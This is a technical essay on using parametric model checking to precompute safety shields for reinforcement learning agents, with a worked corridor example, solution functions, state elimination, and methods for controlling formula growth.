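# Parametric model checking as an alternative to repeated shield synthesis

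## Why a shield is recomputed while its model is being learned

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. It takes an action, observes the result, receives a reward, and gradually comes to prefer the actions that brought more reward. For a robot or a car, some errors are too serious to allow even in training. A shield is a rule that guards against these errors by listing the actions the agent may take in each situation. Engineers derive the rule from a model of the environment, and the agent chooses freely among the allowed actions.

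Such a model contains probabilities, like the chance that a wheel slips, that are usually not known in advance. The agent has to learn them while already acting under the shield. The common practice is resynthesis, which means recomputing the whole shield from scratch after the estimates change. Parametric model checking, a set of methods for analysing models with symbols in place of unknown probabilities, might make this unnecessary. One would compute the shield once, as a function of these probabilities, and then just insert the latest estimates.

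### Risk and threshold

The model is normally a Markov decision process (MDP) with a finite set of states. In each state the agent picks an action, and the probability of moving to each possible next state is fixed and depends only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule that picks the action in each state. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) gives "scheduler" and "strategy" as other names for a policy. Once a policy fixes the action in every state, only the random transitions remain, and the model becomes a Markov chain.

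Some states are bad, such as a collision, a fall, or an empty battery far from the charger. A probabilistic model checker, a program such as PRISM or Storm, takes an MDP and computes the lowest probability, over all policies, of reaching a bad state. This gives the risk of each action, which is the probability of reaching a bad state if the agent takes that action now and follows the safest policy afterwards. An action's risk therefore includes only the danger that later caution cannot remove.

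Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, built a shield on this number. Their main rule allows an action if its risk, multiplied by a factor δ between 0 and 1, is no larger than the risk of the safest action in the same state. The shield allows only the safest actions when δ = 1 and blocks nothing when δ = 0. They also discussed an absolute limit on risk, but warned that it can leave the agent in a state where no action is allowed.

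Later shields still use an absolute limit but add a fallback for that case. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) allows every action whose risk over the next 100 steps is at most a threshold θ, by default 0.05. If no action in a state meets the threshold, the shield allows the safest one and any other whose risk is at most 0.01 higher.

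### The loop

All of this takes the probabilities as given. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, remark that practice seldom meets this requirement. When the probabilities have to come from data, the usual procedure is a loop of four steps:

1. Collect transitions. The agent acts under the current shield, while a table counts how often each action in each state led to each next state.
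2. Estimate probabilities. In the simplest version the estimate is a ratio of counts, so that 2 slips in 20 attempts give 0.1.
3. Model-check. With the new numbers in the MDP, a model checker computes the risk of every action in every state.
4. Replace the shield. The new risks, compared with θ, give a new list of allowed actions, and the agent continues under that list.

Brorholt and colleagues run steps 2 to 4 every 1,000 episodes by default, an episode being one attempt at the task from start to finish, so a run of 10,000 episodes uses ten shields. They call the model estimate and the shield update "the most expensive operations" in their approach. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (Pranger, Bloem and colleagues, 2020) describes an early form of the loop, used to shield traffic light controllers. Its shield minimises a long-run average cost and has no risk threshold, but the program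 also updates the model and computes a new shield after every t time units. The environment in that setting changes, for example when an accident on a highway pushes cars onto smaller roads, so the loop never reaches a final model.

The time a single pass takes depends on the model. For the arcade game Pac-Man, where being caught by a ghost is the bad event, Jansen and colleagues needed 584 seconds to compute the shield for a 9-by-7 maze with one ghost. A 27-by-25 maze with four ghosts took 269,426 calls to the model checker and 19,941 seconds, about five and a half hours on one processor core, although they looked only ten steps ahead. They kept the resulting risks in a lookup table, so δ can change during the game without any new computation. But the risks depend on the probabilities of the ghosts' moves, which they had estimated beforehand. If the ghosts began to move differently, the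 table would be out of date and the risks would have to be recomputed.

Brorholt and colleagues assume that the graph of the MDP, meaning which transitions are possible, is known from the start. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) make the same assumption in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, where they compute a shield from a fixed dataset. Because the graph then stays the same between passes, every pass of the loop solves the same problem with different numbers.

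### A corridor with two routes

A small example shows the effect of the numbers. A robot stands at the entrance of a corridor, in state s, and has two actions. The action "short" reaches the goal with probability 1−p and slips onto a ledge, state e, with probability p. The action "long" reaches the goal with probability 1−q and crashes with probability q. On the ledge, the robot has only one move, which returns it to s with probability 1−p and crashes with probability p. The same p applies in both places because the floor is equally slippery. The threshold is θ = 0.05.

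Suppose the first estimates are p = 0.1 and q = 0.08. The risk of long is simply 0.08. For short, the robot must first slip onto the ledge, and then either slip again or return to s and crash on a later attempt. Call the risk of short x, and assume for the moment that short is also the safest choice after a return. Then

x = 0.1 · (0.1 + 0.9 · x),

which gives x = 0.01 / 0.91, or about 0.011. This is less than 0.08, so the assumption was right. A model checker often reaches the number by repetition: it starts with x = 0 on the right-hand side, obtains 0.01, inserts that, obtains 0.0109, then 0.01098, and stops when the value hardly moves any more. The shield allows short and blocks long.

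With more data, the estimates become p = 0.25 and q = 0.03. The risk of long is now 0.03. After a return from the ledge, long is the safest choice, so the risk of short is 0.25 · (0.25 + 0.75 · 0.03), or about 0.068. The shield allows long and blocks short. The two lists of allowed actions have no action in common, and the second could not have been derived from the first. The table adds two more estimates.

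| Estimate | Risk of short | Risk of long | Allowed in s |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1, q = 0.08 | 0.011 | 0.08 | short |
| p = 0.25, q = 0.03 | 0.068 | 0.03 | long |
| p = 0.21, q = 0.01 | 0.046 | 0.01 | both |
| p = 0.3, q = 0.1 | 0.111 | 0.10 | long, by the fallback |

Keeping an old shield can be worse than having none. If the true values are p = 0.25 and q = 0.03 and the first shield stays in place, the robot has to take short at every attempt and crashes with probability 0.077, while the shield blocks an action with a risk of 0.03. A small sample can cause this, since twenty attempts with a true p of 0.25 contain two slips or fewer about 9% of the time. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that, in general, statistical errors in single-number estimates compromise the shield's guarantee. Computing the shield in advance does not remove the problem, because looking up a wrong estimate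 returns a wrong list.

The third row of the table shows a weakness of the threshold. Both actions pass because each is acceptable if the robot is careful afterwards. A robot that takes short every time is never careful afterwards, so it crashes with probability 0.053, which is above the threshold, without breaking the shield's rule. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) study this gap between the risk of single actions and the risk of a whole run in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. They prove that no shield can both keep every run within a probability limit and leave every safe policy unchanged. Galesloot and colleagues knowingly accept the gap and disregard past risk to keep the computation tractable. A shield computed once has the same gap because it reproduces the same rule.

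The fallback applies in the last row because neither action meets the threshold. Long is the safer action, and short's risk is slightly more than 0.01 higher, so only long remains. The fallback applies at the ledge even at the first estimate, because the only move there has a risk of 0.11 and the robot would otherwise have no permitted move.

### Models with unknown probabilities

With its probabilities written as p and q, the corridor is a parametric MDP, which is an MDP whose transition probabilities are expressions in unknown parameters. If the robot always takes short, no choice is left and the model becomes a parametric Markov chain in which only p matters. Junges, Ábrahám and colleagues (2019) define these models formally in *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models*. They allow quotients of polynomials as transition probabilities, but note that most models in use contain nothing more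 complicated than p and 1−p.

An instantiation assigns a number to every parameter, which turns the parametric model into an ordinary one. The first estimate, p = 0.1 and q = 0.08, is an instantiation. The values must give valid probabilities, which rules out p = 1.2 because the probability of reaching the goal would be negative. Most methods also require the values to be graph-preserving, which means that no possible transition gets probability zero. In the corridor, values are graph-preserving when p and q are both strictly between 0 and 1. At p = 0 the robot can never slip, so the transition from s to the ledge disappears and the graph changes.

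A region is a set of instantiations, usually a box with a lower and an upper bound for each parameter, such as p between 0.05 and 0.15 and q between 0.02 and 0.10. Data never determine a probability exactly, so regions are useful in learning because they can cover all the instantiations that are still plausible instead of only the best guess.

Interval MDPs look similar, and several of the shields computed from data rely on them. In an interval MDP, each transition probability can take any value between a lower and an upper bound, independently of the transitions elsewhere in the model. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, point out that the intervals ignore that several transitions may depend on one shared quantity. If the box above is turned into an interval MDP, the probability of slipping can be 0.05 at the entrance and 0.15 on the ledge,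 although no value of p produces that combination. In the corridor, the extra models don't affect a worst-case calculation, because slipping is bad in both places and the worst case puts both probabilities at 0.15. The difference matters when a large value of a parameter helps in one state and hurts in another, which Jansen, Junges and Katoen (2022), in *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models*, describe as frequent when parameters recur.

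### The question

Given a parametric MDP, a set of bad states and a threshold θ, the task is to find, for each state and each action, the set of all graph-preserving instantiations at which the risk of the action is at most θ. These sets are computed once, before learning starts. Whenever the data yield a new estimate, an action is allowed if the estimate lies in the action's set.

The set for the action long contains every instantiation with q at most 0.05, whatever the value of p. For the action short, the boundary depends on both parameters, because a robot that returns from the ledge may do best to take long the next time. The set for short includes (0.1, 0.08) but not (0.25, 0.03). Describing these sets gets more complicated as the model grows, because an instantiation belongs to a set if some later policy keeps the probability of a crash low enough, and that policy can differ between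 instantiations. In the corridor, the safest policy takes short at the first estimate and long at the second.

The fallback fits the same scheme because whether it applies also depends only on p and q. However, the sets for the plain threshold are not enough to reproduce it, since part of its boundary lies where two risks differ by exactly 0.01. The scheme can also account for uncertainty in the estimate by looking up a box of plausible values instead of a single point, and allowing the action only if the entire box lies within the action's set.

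Junges and colleagues study the general version of the problem, called parameter synthesis. Given a parametric model and a specification, such as "the probability of a crash is at most 0.05", they divide the parameter space into an accepting region, where the specification holds everywhere, and a rejecting region, where it fails everywhere. The exact border is usually a curve, so they often settle for boxes that cover, say, 95% of the space and leave the rest inconclusive. They need this division for only one starting state, whereas a shield needs one for every state and action. With four actions per state, a model of 2,000 states, the largest in the experiments of Brorholt and colleagues, already needs 8,000 divisions.

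Whether this is worth doing depends on how much computation it takes to prepare the sets and to consult them. Preparation happens once, before the agent starts, so it can take hours, but for a large model it may run out of memory or never finish. The program then consults the sets at every new estimate. An advantage over resynthesis is that it can consult the set for one state and action alone, when the agent gets there, whereas a model checker computes the risks of many states together because they depend on each other. But an exact description of a set may be so long that evaluating it takes more time than running the model checker again. A coarse description in boxes is quick to search, but if an estimate falls into the inconclusive part, the program has to run the model checker anyway.

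Preparation saves time overall if it takes less time than the time saved per update multiplied by the number of updates. With ten updates in a run, it can take at most ten times as long as one ordinary synthesis, even if consulting the result takes no time. A traffic light that adapts its shield for months makes many more updates, so its preparation can take longer.

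## Failure probability written as a formula, 2004 to 2011

The oldest form of such preparation applies to parametric Markov chains, in which a fixed policy has already removed the agent's choices. In these models, one formula gives the probability of reaching a bad state for all parameter values. Two lines of work arrived at this formula independently in 2004. Daws (2005), in *Symbolic and Parametric Model Checking of Discrete-Time Markov Chains*, a 2004 conference paper printed the following year, computed it with a method borrowed from automata theory. Lanotte (2004), in *Decidability results for parametric probabilistic transition systems with an application to security*, looked for parameter values that maximise or minimise the probability of reaching a given state. The application was a non-repudiation protocol, an exchange of messages in which neither party can later deny having taken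 part. Good parameter values make it as likely as possible that neither party ends up with an advantage. Lanotte, Maggiolo-Schettini and Troina (2007) published a fuller version, *Parametric probabilistic transition systems for system design and analysis*.

### Linear equations with symbols in them

The formula exists because the probabilities of reaching a state solve a system of linear equations. Take the corridor and fix the policy to short, so that q plays no part. Let x be the probability of a crash from the entrance s, and y the probability of a crash from the ledge e. From s the robot can only crash by way of the ledge, and from there it either crashes at once or returns to s. This gives two equations:

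x = p · y

y = p + (1−p) · x

Inserting the second into the first gives x = p² + p(1−p) · x, and collecting x on one side gives

x = p² / (1 − p + p²).

At p = 0.1 this is 0.01 / 0.91, or about 0.011, which matches the risk in the first row of the earlier table. At p = 0.25 it is 0.077, the crash probability of the robot whose outdated shield forces it to take short every time. For the ledge, the equations give y = p / (1 − p + p²), or about 0.11 at p = 0.1.

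Both results are quotients of two polynomials in p, and the same is true of every parametric Markov chain. The equations are linear in the unknowns x and y, and p appears only in the coefficients. Solving them takes only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, which turn quotients of polynomials into other such quotients. Jansen and colleagues say the result is commonly called a "solution function". They solve a chain that has the same graph as the corridor but two separate parameters, say r for the step onto the ledge and t for the return. Their solution is r(1−t) / (1−rt), and setting r = p and t = 1−p gives the corridor formula.

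Programs solve the symbolic equations directly because the iteration that model checkers often use for numbers would never arrive at the quotient. Starting from x = 0, it would produce p², then p² + p³ − p⁴, and then a longer polynomial in each round. Deciding when to stop would also be hard, because the size of the remaining error depends on the unknown p.

### Removing states one at a time

With two unknowns the substitution is easy to do by hand. For larger models, state elimination does the same calculation on the graph. In 2009 Hahn, Hermanns and Zhang, in *Probabilistic Reachability for Parametric Markov Models*, described a version that runs as follows:

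1. Prepare the graph. Remove every state that the chain cannot reach from the start, and every state from which it cannot reach the target. If the target is a crash, the corridor's goal disappears, because a robot at the goal no longer crashes.
2. Pick a state other than the start and the target, and go through all pairs of a predecessor and a successor of that state.
3. Add a shortcut for each pair. Suppose the predecessor leads to the state with probability a, the state leads to the successor with probability b and back to itself with probability c, and a direct transition from predecessor to successor already has probability d. The new direct transition gets the probability d + a·b / (1−c).
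4. Delete the state and return to step 2, until only the start and the target are left.
5. Remove the last self-loop by rescaling. If the start leads back to itself with probability c, divide the probability of moving from the start to the target by 1−c.

Dividing by 1−c accounts for the chain going round a loop zero times, once, twice and so on, because the sum 1 + c + c² + … equals 1 / (1−c).

In the corridor, the ledge is the only state to remove. Its predecessor is s, and its successors are s and the crash. Removing it creates a shortcut from s to the crash with probability p · p and one from s back to s with probability p(1−p). Rescaling then gives a crash probability of p² / (1 − p(1−p)), which matches the formula from the equations.

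Automata theory uses the same procedure to turn a finite automaton into a regular expression. A finite automaton is a graph with a letter on each edge, and a regular expression is a compact description of all the words that its paths spell out between the start and a final state. Daws treated the transition probabilities as letters. If the letters in the corridor are "slip" for the step onto the ledge, "return" for the way back and "fall" for the crash, all paths to a crash fit the expression

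(slip return)* slip fall,

where the star stands for any number of repetitions, including none. To get a probability, Daws replaced sequences by products, alternatives by sums, and a starred expression with value r by 1 / (1−r). The expression above becomes 1 / (1 − p(1−p)) times p times p. Hahn and colleagues skip the expression and write quotients on the edges from the beginning, which lets their program cancel terms after each removal, before they pile up. The idea itself is older than either paper. As Filieri, Tamburrelli and Ghezzi, in *Supporting Self-adaptation via Quantitative Verification and Sensitivity Analysis at Run Time*, point out, stochastic control theory had used the algorithm before, for another purpose.

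A formula of this kind is correct for all graph-preserving instantiations. Hahn and colleagues prove this correctness under a weaker condition, that the chain can still reach the target from every state that remains after step 1. This includes p = 1 in the corridor, where the robot slips twice in a row and the formula correctly gives 1. The formula still gives a number when p is not a valid probability. For p = 1.2, it gives about 1.16.

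Hahn and colleagues implemented their algorithm in a tool called PARAM. The model checker PRISM now has a similar function. According to its manual page *Parametric Model Checking*, the output for some properties is also a quotient of polynomials in the parameters.

### A die made from two coins

The corridor formula has one parameter and always increases with it. A standard example in the literature is less simple. Knuth and Yao described a procedure that imitates a six-sided die by flipping a fair coin several times. As a Markov chain it has 13 states, seven for the flips and six for the results. Jansen and colleagues use a version with two coins of unknown bias. Let p and q, for the length of this example, be the probabilities that the first and the second coin land heads. For one of the six faces, the solution function is

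p(1−q)(1−p) / (1−pq).

The numerator is the probability of the direct route to this face, which is heads with the first coin, tails with the second and tails with the first again. The denominator accounts for a loop. If the second coin and then the first land heads, the procedure returns to the second coin's throw, with probability pq each time. With fair coins the formula gives 1/8 divided by 3/4, which is 1/6, as for a fair die. With p = 0.4 and q = 0.7 the face comes up only 10% of the time. At p = q = 1 the procedure repeats the loop forever and never shows the face, but the formula gives 0/0. The proof by Hahn and colleagues does not cover this point, because the chain can no longer reach the face.

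Here a larger p makes the face more likely at the first throw and less likely at the last. With q = 0.5, the probability of the face rises until p is about 0.59 and then falls. This matters when the data give a range for p instead of a single value. In the corridor, if a 95% confidence interval for the slip probability runs from 0.05 to 0.15, inserting the two ends is enough to show that the crash probability lies between 0.003 and 0.026, with at least 95% confidence. For the die, if p ranges from 0.5 to 0.7, the probability of the face is 0.167 at the lower end and 0.162 at the upper end, but it peaks at 0.172 inside the range. A program that carries such ranges through a formula therefore also has to look for extremes inside the range.

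Lanotte had worked on the problem of finding these extremes. Hahn and colleagues cite that work as showing that the problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case. This does not fit the later results. For polynomial transition probabilities, Jansen and colleagues reduce the question of whether some parameter values reach a given probability to polynomial inequalities over the real numbers. An algorithm can always decide these, although it may take very long when there are many parameters.

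### Formulas prepared before the software runs

Software engineers had a problem similar to updating a shield when its model changes. A web service depends on components whose failure rates change while it runs, and it should detect in time that it is about to miss its reliability target. Running a model checker after each change can take too long, particularly on a small device such as a sensor network node. In *Run-Time Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking*, Filieri, Ghezzi and Tamburrelli (2011) moved most of the work to before the software starts. They called the method WM, for "working mom", after the habit of cooking meals ahead and warming them up later.

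At design time, an engineer supplies a Markov chain of the software, marks the transition probabilities that may change, and states the requirements. The program turns each requirement into a formula in the marked probabilities and a threshold. At run time, a monitor estimates the current values of these probabilities from the running system. The program then inserts them into the formula and compares the result with the threshold, without exploring the model. If the requirement fails, the software can reconfigure itself.

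Filieri and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a web application that has to answer at least 99.9% of requests successfully. Five probabilities can change. Let u be the probability that the server is unavailable, h and g the hit rates of the caches for files and for data, and f and k the probabilities that the file server and the database refuse a request because they have too many connections. After factoring, their formula for the probability of success is

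(1−u) · (1 − 0.7 · (1−h) · f − 0.144375 · (1−g) · k).

The number 0.144375 combines the fixed probabilities on the way to the data cache, including a self-loop for requests that the web server redirects to itself. The only loop in the model has a fixed probability, so the formula has no parameters in a denominator. With u = 0.0005, h = 0.8, g = 0.9 and f = k = 0.001, the probability of success is about 0.99935, which meets the target. If the hit rate h of the file cache drops to 0.2, the probability falls to about 0.99893, which is below the target. Detecting this violation takes only a few multiplications.

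They give two procedures for the design-time step. One uses the matrix of expected visits, (I−Q)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix and Q contains the transition probabilities between states in which the run has not yet ended. A robot that always takes short visits the ledge p / (1−p+p²) times on average, and each visit ends in a crash with probability p, so multiplying the two gives the crash formula again. To compute entries of this matrix, the program first expands determinants along the few rows that contain symbols, then computes the rest with ordinary arithmetic. The other procedure solves the equations by Gaussian elimination, in an order that keeps as many coefficients as possible at zero.

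Preparation with the matrix procedure took at most 331 seconds for random chains of up to 30 states and 30 parameters, but the largest chains nearly filled eight gigabytes of memory. Gaussian elimination scaled better, taking at most five minutes for chains of 100 states with up to 45 parameters. PARAM took more than five hours on chains of more than 80 states with only ten parametric transitions. Filieri and colleagues had switched off its option to merge equivalent states, to compare only the elimination algorithms. PARAM might have done better on models with many symmetries.

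For the run-time step, they generated 128 random chains with 50 to 500 states and about ten outgoing transitions per state. Four states in each chain had unknown probabilities, which gave about 40 parameters. They compiled the formulas into C code and compared them with PRISM and a second model checker, MRMC. Both model checkers slowed down quickly as the number of states grew. Evaluating the formulas took almost the same time for all sizes, because their length depended mostly on the number of parameters, which stayed about the same. It was also orders of magnitude faster than running either model checker, even though the PRISM times exclude building the model.

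If a formula takes five minutes to prepare and each evaluation saves a tenth of a second, a web service that checks itself every second recovers the preparation time in 50 minutes. With only ten shield updates in a run, each would have to save 30 seconds to recover it. But a small device may have to answer within milliseconds, and then it makes sense to spend hours preparing the formula on a large computer, even if that takes more time overall.

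Long formulas also cause problems when compiled into code. The preparation step uses exact fractions, but the compiled program uses floating-point numbers, and how much rounding errors grow can depend on how a quotient is written. Filieri and colleagues therefore used the algebra program Maple to rearrange the formulas. They chose C over Java because a long formula can exceed Java's limit on the size of a single method.

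Filieri and Ghezzi, in *Further Steps Towards Efficient Runtime Verification*, extended the method so that a formula can also give the expected value of a quantity such as the energy or time a run uses. For the robot that always takes short, the expected number of moves is (1+p) / (1−p+p²), or about 1.21 at p = 0.1. The journal article by Filieri and colleagues adds sensitivity analysis, which measures how strongly each parameter affects the result. In the corridor, an error of 0.01 in the estimate of p changes the crash probability by about 0.002 near p = 0.1 and by about 0.007 near p = 0.25. A program could use such figures to decide which transitions the agent should try more often before it relies on the estimate.

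Filieri and colleagues state two assumptions behind this approach. Engineers must know in advance which probabilities can change, and these must be a small fraction of the total. They write that the approach would be impractical if all transitions were variable. The first assumption suits a shield whose graph is known from the start. The second is harder to meet because an agent that estimates probabilities from counts, like Brorholt and colleagues' agent, has a separate unknown for nearly every transition. The corridor avoids this problem only because the entrance and the ledge share the same p.

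### From a fixed policy to the agent's choices

The risk of an action is the probability of a crash if the safest policy is followed afterwards. A formula for a parametric Markov chain gives the crash probability under a policy fixed in advance. The safest policy is at least as safe as the fixed one, so the formula gives an upper bound on the risk. A shield could use the formula with a backup policy, such as "always take short", and allow an action only if the result is at most the threshold θ. If the parameter values are correct, the shield would never allow an action whose risk exceeds θ.

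The drawback is that this shield blocks too much. For a robot that always takes short, the formula stays below θ = 0.05 as long as p is at most about 0.205. At the earlier estimate of p = 0.21 and q = 0.01, the formula gives 0.053, so the shield would block short even though its risk is only 0.046. If the robot takes long after returning from the ledge, the crash probability is p² + p(1−p)q. The risk of short is the smaller of the two values, and which one is smaller depends on p and q.

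State elimination needs one probability on each transition, and a state with two actions offers two alternatives with nothing to decide between them. Hahn and colleagues therefore encode the choices as extra parameters that can only be 0 or 1, which turns a parametric MDP into a parametric Markov chain. In the corridor, let b be 1 if the robot takes short at s and 0 if it takes long. Elimination then gives the crash probability from s as

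(b · p² + (1−b) · q) / (1 − b · p(1−p)),

which covers both policies in one formula. But a program still has to find the safest values of these switches, and they change with p and q. The minimum over them is, in general, not a quotient of polynomials in p and q, because its graph has a kink where the safest policy changes. One way out is to try every setting at each update and take the smallest value. The corridor has only two settings, but a model with 20 states and two actions in each already has more than a million. Filieri and colleagues left models with choices to future work.

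## Why the formulas grow, and the remedies tried since 2009

The formulas in the previous section were short because their models were small or had few parameters. In a larger model, the formula for a single fixed policy can be larger than the model itself. Part of this growth comes from how a program computes the formula, and a better program avoids it. The rest is inherent in the function, and a program can at most write the function more compactly.

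### Regular expressions longer than the automaton

Daws's method builds the complete regular expression before it inserts any probabilities. Removing a state with three predecessors and three successors creates nine shortcuts, each with its own copy of the expression for the state's self-loop, and later removals copy these copies. Hahn and colleagues identified this as the method's bottleneck. For an automaton with n states, they cite a bound of n^Θ(log n) on the length of the expression, where the exponent grows in proportion to the logarithm of n. If the exponent were exactly the base-2 logarithm, 16 states would give a length of 65,536, and 32 states about 34 million.

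They compared it with their own method, which cancels common factors after each removal. The comparison used a model with two parameters, in which a server visits several stations in turn. The formula gives the probability that the server serves the first station before any other.

| Stations | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the regular expression | 191 | 645 | 2,294 | 8,463 | 32,011 |
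| Terms in the quotient | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 |

Each additional station makes the expression more than three times as long but adds only two terms to the quotient.

This works only if the quotients simplify. Hahn and colleagues still give a worst-case size of n^O(log n) for the final function. They expect that case only when no quotient simplifies at any step, which essentially requires a separate parameter on every transition. They call such a model pathological because hand-built models seldom have more than a handful of parameters. But an agent that estimates every transition from its own counts produces such a model.

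### One term for every subset of parameters

Even the bound of n^O(log n) is too low if a program multiplies out all brackets. The survey by Jansen and colleagues shows this with a chain in which a run has to pass n steps in a row and fails at step i with probability xᵢ. The probability of passing all of them is the product of the factors 1−xᵢ. For n = 3, multiplying out gives

(1−x₁)(1−x₂)(1−x₃) = 1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ − x₁x₂x₃.

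The result has eight monomials, one for each subset of the three parameters, and none of them cancel. With n parameters there are 2ⁿ monomials, so a chain with 20 parameters and only 22 states has a solution function with 1,048,576 monomials.

Hutschenreiter, Baier and Klein (2017) used a similar family of chains in *Parametric Markov Chains* to correct an earlier result. Lanotte and colleagues had stated that a program can compute the solution function as a quotient of multiplied-out polynomials in polynomial time, that is, in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. This holds for one parameter but not for arbitrarily many, because just writing down 2ⁿ monomials takes exponential time.

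The size of the formula depends much less on the number of states than on the number of parameters. If all 20 steps are equally slippery and share one parameter p, the function is (1−p)²⁰, which expands to only 21 monomials. Models like the corridor benefit from this.

### Factors and shared subexpressions

The function for 20 separate parameters stays short in factored form. Evaluating it takes 20 subtractions and 19 multiplications, whereas evaluating the multiplied-out version term by term takes more than nine million multiplications. The model checker Storm therefore stores numerators and denominators partly factored and caches earlier results. To multiply two factored polynomials, it just joins their lists of factors. When the same factor appears in the numerator and denominator, Storm can cancel it without further work.

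Formulas grow when addition keeps them from factoring. The probability that a run of the same chain fails at some step is 1 minus the product. For two steps this is x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, and for 20 steps it is a polynomial with 1,048,575 monomials. Neither can be factored. A shield uses the probability of a crash, so it would often need the form that does not factor.

Shared subexpressions solve this particular problem. The program stores the operations that lead to the result instead of the result itself. Here they are "compute the product, then subtract it from 1", which makes 40 operations. A list of operations in which later steps can reuse earlier results is called an arithmetic circuit. Hahn and colleagues count on the order of n³ operations on quotients for state elimination on n states, so a circuit that records them has about that length for any number of parameters.

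But evaluating this circuit means repeating the whole elimination with numbers. The circuit saves time only where large parts of the model contain no parameters, because the program can compute those parts in advance. If every transition has its own unknown, the program can compute almost nothing in advance, and an ordinary model checker may well be faster, since it can stop iterating once the values hardly change. A circuit also does not show where the risk crosses the threshold θ, so it helps look up a single estimate but not describe the set of parameter values at which an action is allowed.

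### Elimination without common divisors

To keep quotients short, a program has to find the greatest common divisor of the numerator and denominator after each step. This is easy for polynomials in one parameter but takes a lot of computation for polynomials in several. Hutschenreiter and colleagues avoided computing these divisors by using fraction-free Gaussian elimination, a technique that probably goes back to the nineteenth-century mathematician Camille Jordan. To their knowledge, nobody had tried it on parametric Markov chains before.

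Ordinary Gaussian elimination removes an unknown from an equation by subtracting a suitable multiple of another equation. Finding the multiple takes a division, which leaves a fraction when the coefficients are symbolic. Cross-multiplying avoids the fraction by multiplying each equation by the other's coefficient of the unknown before subtracting. However, this can double the degree of the polynomials at every step, so ten steps can raise it from 1 to 1,024.

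Each step of the fraction-free method uses one coefficient, called the pivot, to remove an unknown from the other equations. From the second step on, the method also divides every new coefficient by the previous step's pivot. This division never leaves a remainder, so the program does not have to search for a divisor. If the transition probabilities are linear, the degree of the coefficients then grows by at most 1 per step and is at most 11 after ten steps.

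A longer version of the corridor shows the division at work. Let there be three ledges, one below the other. Every slip, with probability p, takes the robot one ledge further down, and a slip on the lowest ledge is a crash. Every successful move takes it one ledge back up, or from the top ledge to the entrance. Write u for p(1−p). The elimination ends with the coefficient

(1−2u)(1−u) − u(1−u)².

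Dividing both terms by the previous pivot, 1 − u, leaves a coefficient of 1 − 3u + u², whose degree in p is 4 instead of 6. The crash probability from the entrance is p⁴ / (1 − 3u + u²), or about 0.00014 at p = 0.1.

This method yields the main theorem on the growth of the solution function. As Jansen and colleagues state it, the time to compute the function is exponential in the number of parameters, but polynomial in the number of states and in the degree of the transition probabilities. The number of parameters has this effect because it determines how many monomials a polynomial of a given degree can have. In a chain of 100 states with linear transition probabilities, the degree is at most 100, and a polynomial of that degree has at most 101 monomials in one parameter, 5,151 in two, and about 97 million in five.

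Hutschenreiter and colleagues built the method into Storm and compared it with Storm's two existing solvers, with a limit of 30 minutes per run. In the first model they tested, every state leads to every other, and each transition has its own parameter. Crowds is a protocol that hides who sent a message by forwarding the message through randomly chosen users.

| Model | Equations | Parameters | Storm's existing solvers | Fraction-free |
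|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 5 | 30 | 42 and 44 s | 2 s |
| Complete graph | 6 | 42 | over 30 min | 221 s |
| Crowds | 2,928 | 2 | about 6 s | 1,272 s |
| Crowds, equivalent states merged | 40 | 2 | under 0.1 s | 0.02 s |

On the complete graphs, the existing solvers spent most of their time computing common divisors, even though they kept polynomials partly factored. With seven states and 56 parameters, every solver timed out. Seven states is tiny for a model of an agent, so computing a full formula is infeasible if every transition is unknown and the graph is this dense.

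On the large version of Crowds, the new method performed much worse. One likely reason is that the implementation stored the equations as a full matrix, including all the zeros, and Hutschenreiter and colleagues expected a sparse version to do better. The method offers little benefit in models without loops whose transition probabilities are polynomials, because no denominators arise and common divisors take almost no time to compute. The method also doesn't fully reduce its quotients. Reducing them at the end took another 22 seconds for the six-state graph and exceeded the time limit for the unmerged Crowds model in the table.

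### Order, merging and fragments

The order in which a program removes states can matter as much as the method. Removing a state with ten predecessors and ten successors creates up to 100 shortcuts, while removing one with one predecessor and two successors creates two. It is therefore usually better to remove states with few connections early, since the others may lose connections in the meantime. Finding the best order is NP-hard even for automata without loops, so nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it. Programs therefore rely on rules of thumb, such as counting incoming transitions. Some fix the order at the start, and others revise it as the expressions on the transitions grow.

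Hutschenreiter and colleagues noticed the effect of equation order by accident. They ran plain Gaussian elimination with Storm's factored fractions on a protocol with five processes and five parameters. In one instance with 31 equations, it finished in 253 seconds, while Storm's two solvers took 369 and 1,597 seconds. They attributed its lead over the faster solver mainly to a different order of the equations.

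Merging equivalent states before the elimination can save even more. Hahn and colleagues reduced a Crowds model from 111,098 states to 127, which cut the time from 1,670 seconds to 8, including the merging. But two states can merge only if they have the same expression for the probability of moving to each group of states. In the model of another protocol, which assigns network addresses, no states could merge. Separate parameters on every transition would rule out most merging, because different parameters give different expressions.

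Another remedy is to split the model and solve the parts separately. Suppose the robot must pass through ten corridors in a row, each with its own slip probability pᵢ, and always takes short. It gets through corridor i with probability (1−pᵢ) / (1−pᵢ+pᵢ²). Multiplying out the product for all ten corridors gives a quotient with 1,024 monomials in the numerator and 59,049 in the denominator, while the ten separate quotients have five terms each. If new data change only p₃, the program needs to re-evaluate only the third quotient and multiply the ten results.

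The natural places to cut are between strongly connected components, groups of states that can all reach one another. Each corridor is such a group, because the robot can go back and forth between entrance and ledge but never returns from a later corridor. Fang, Calinescu and colleagues (2021) allow more liberal cuts into fragments. According to Jansen and colleagues, this made computations up to several orders of magnitude faster and the formulas more compact. The benefit depends on finding cuts that few transitions cross, and a complete graph has none.

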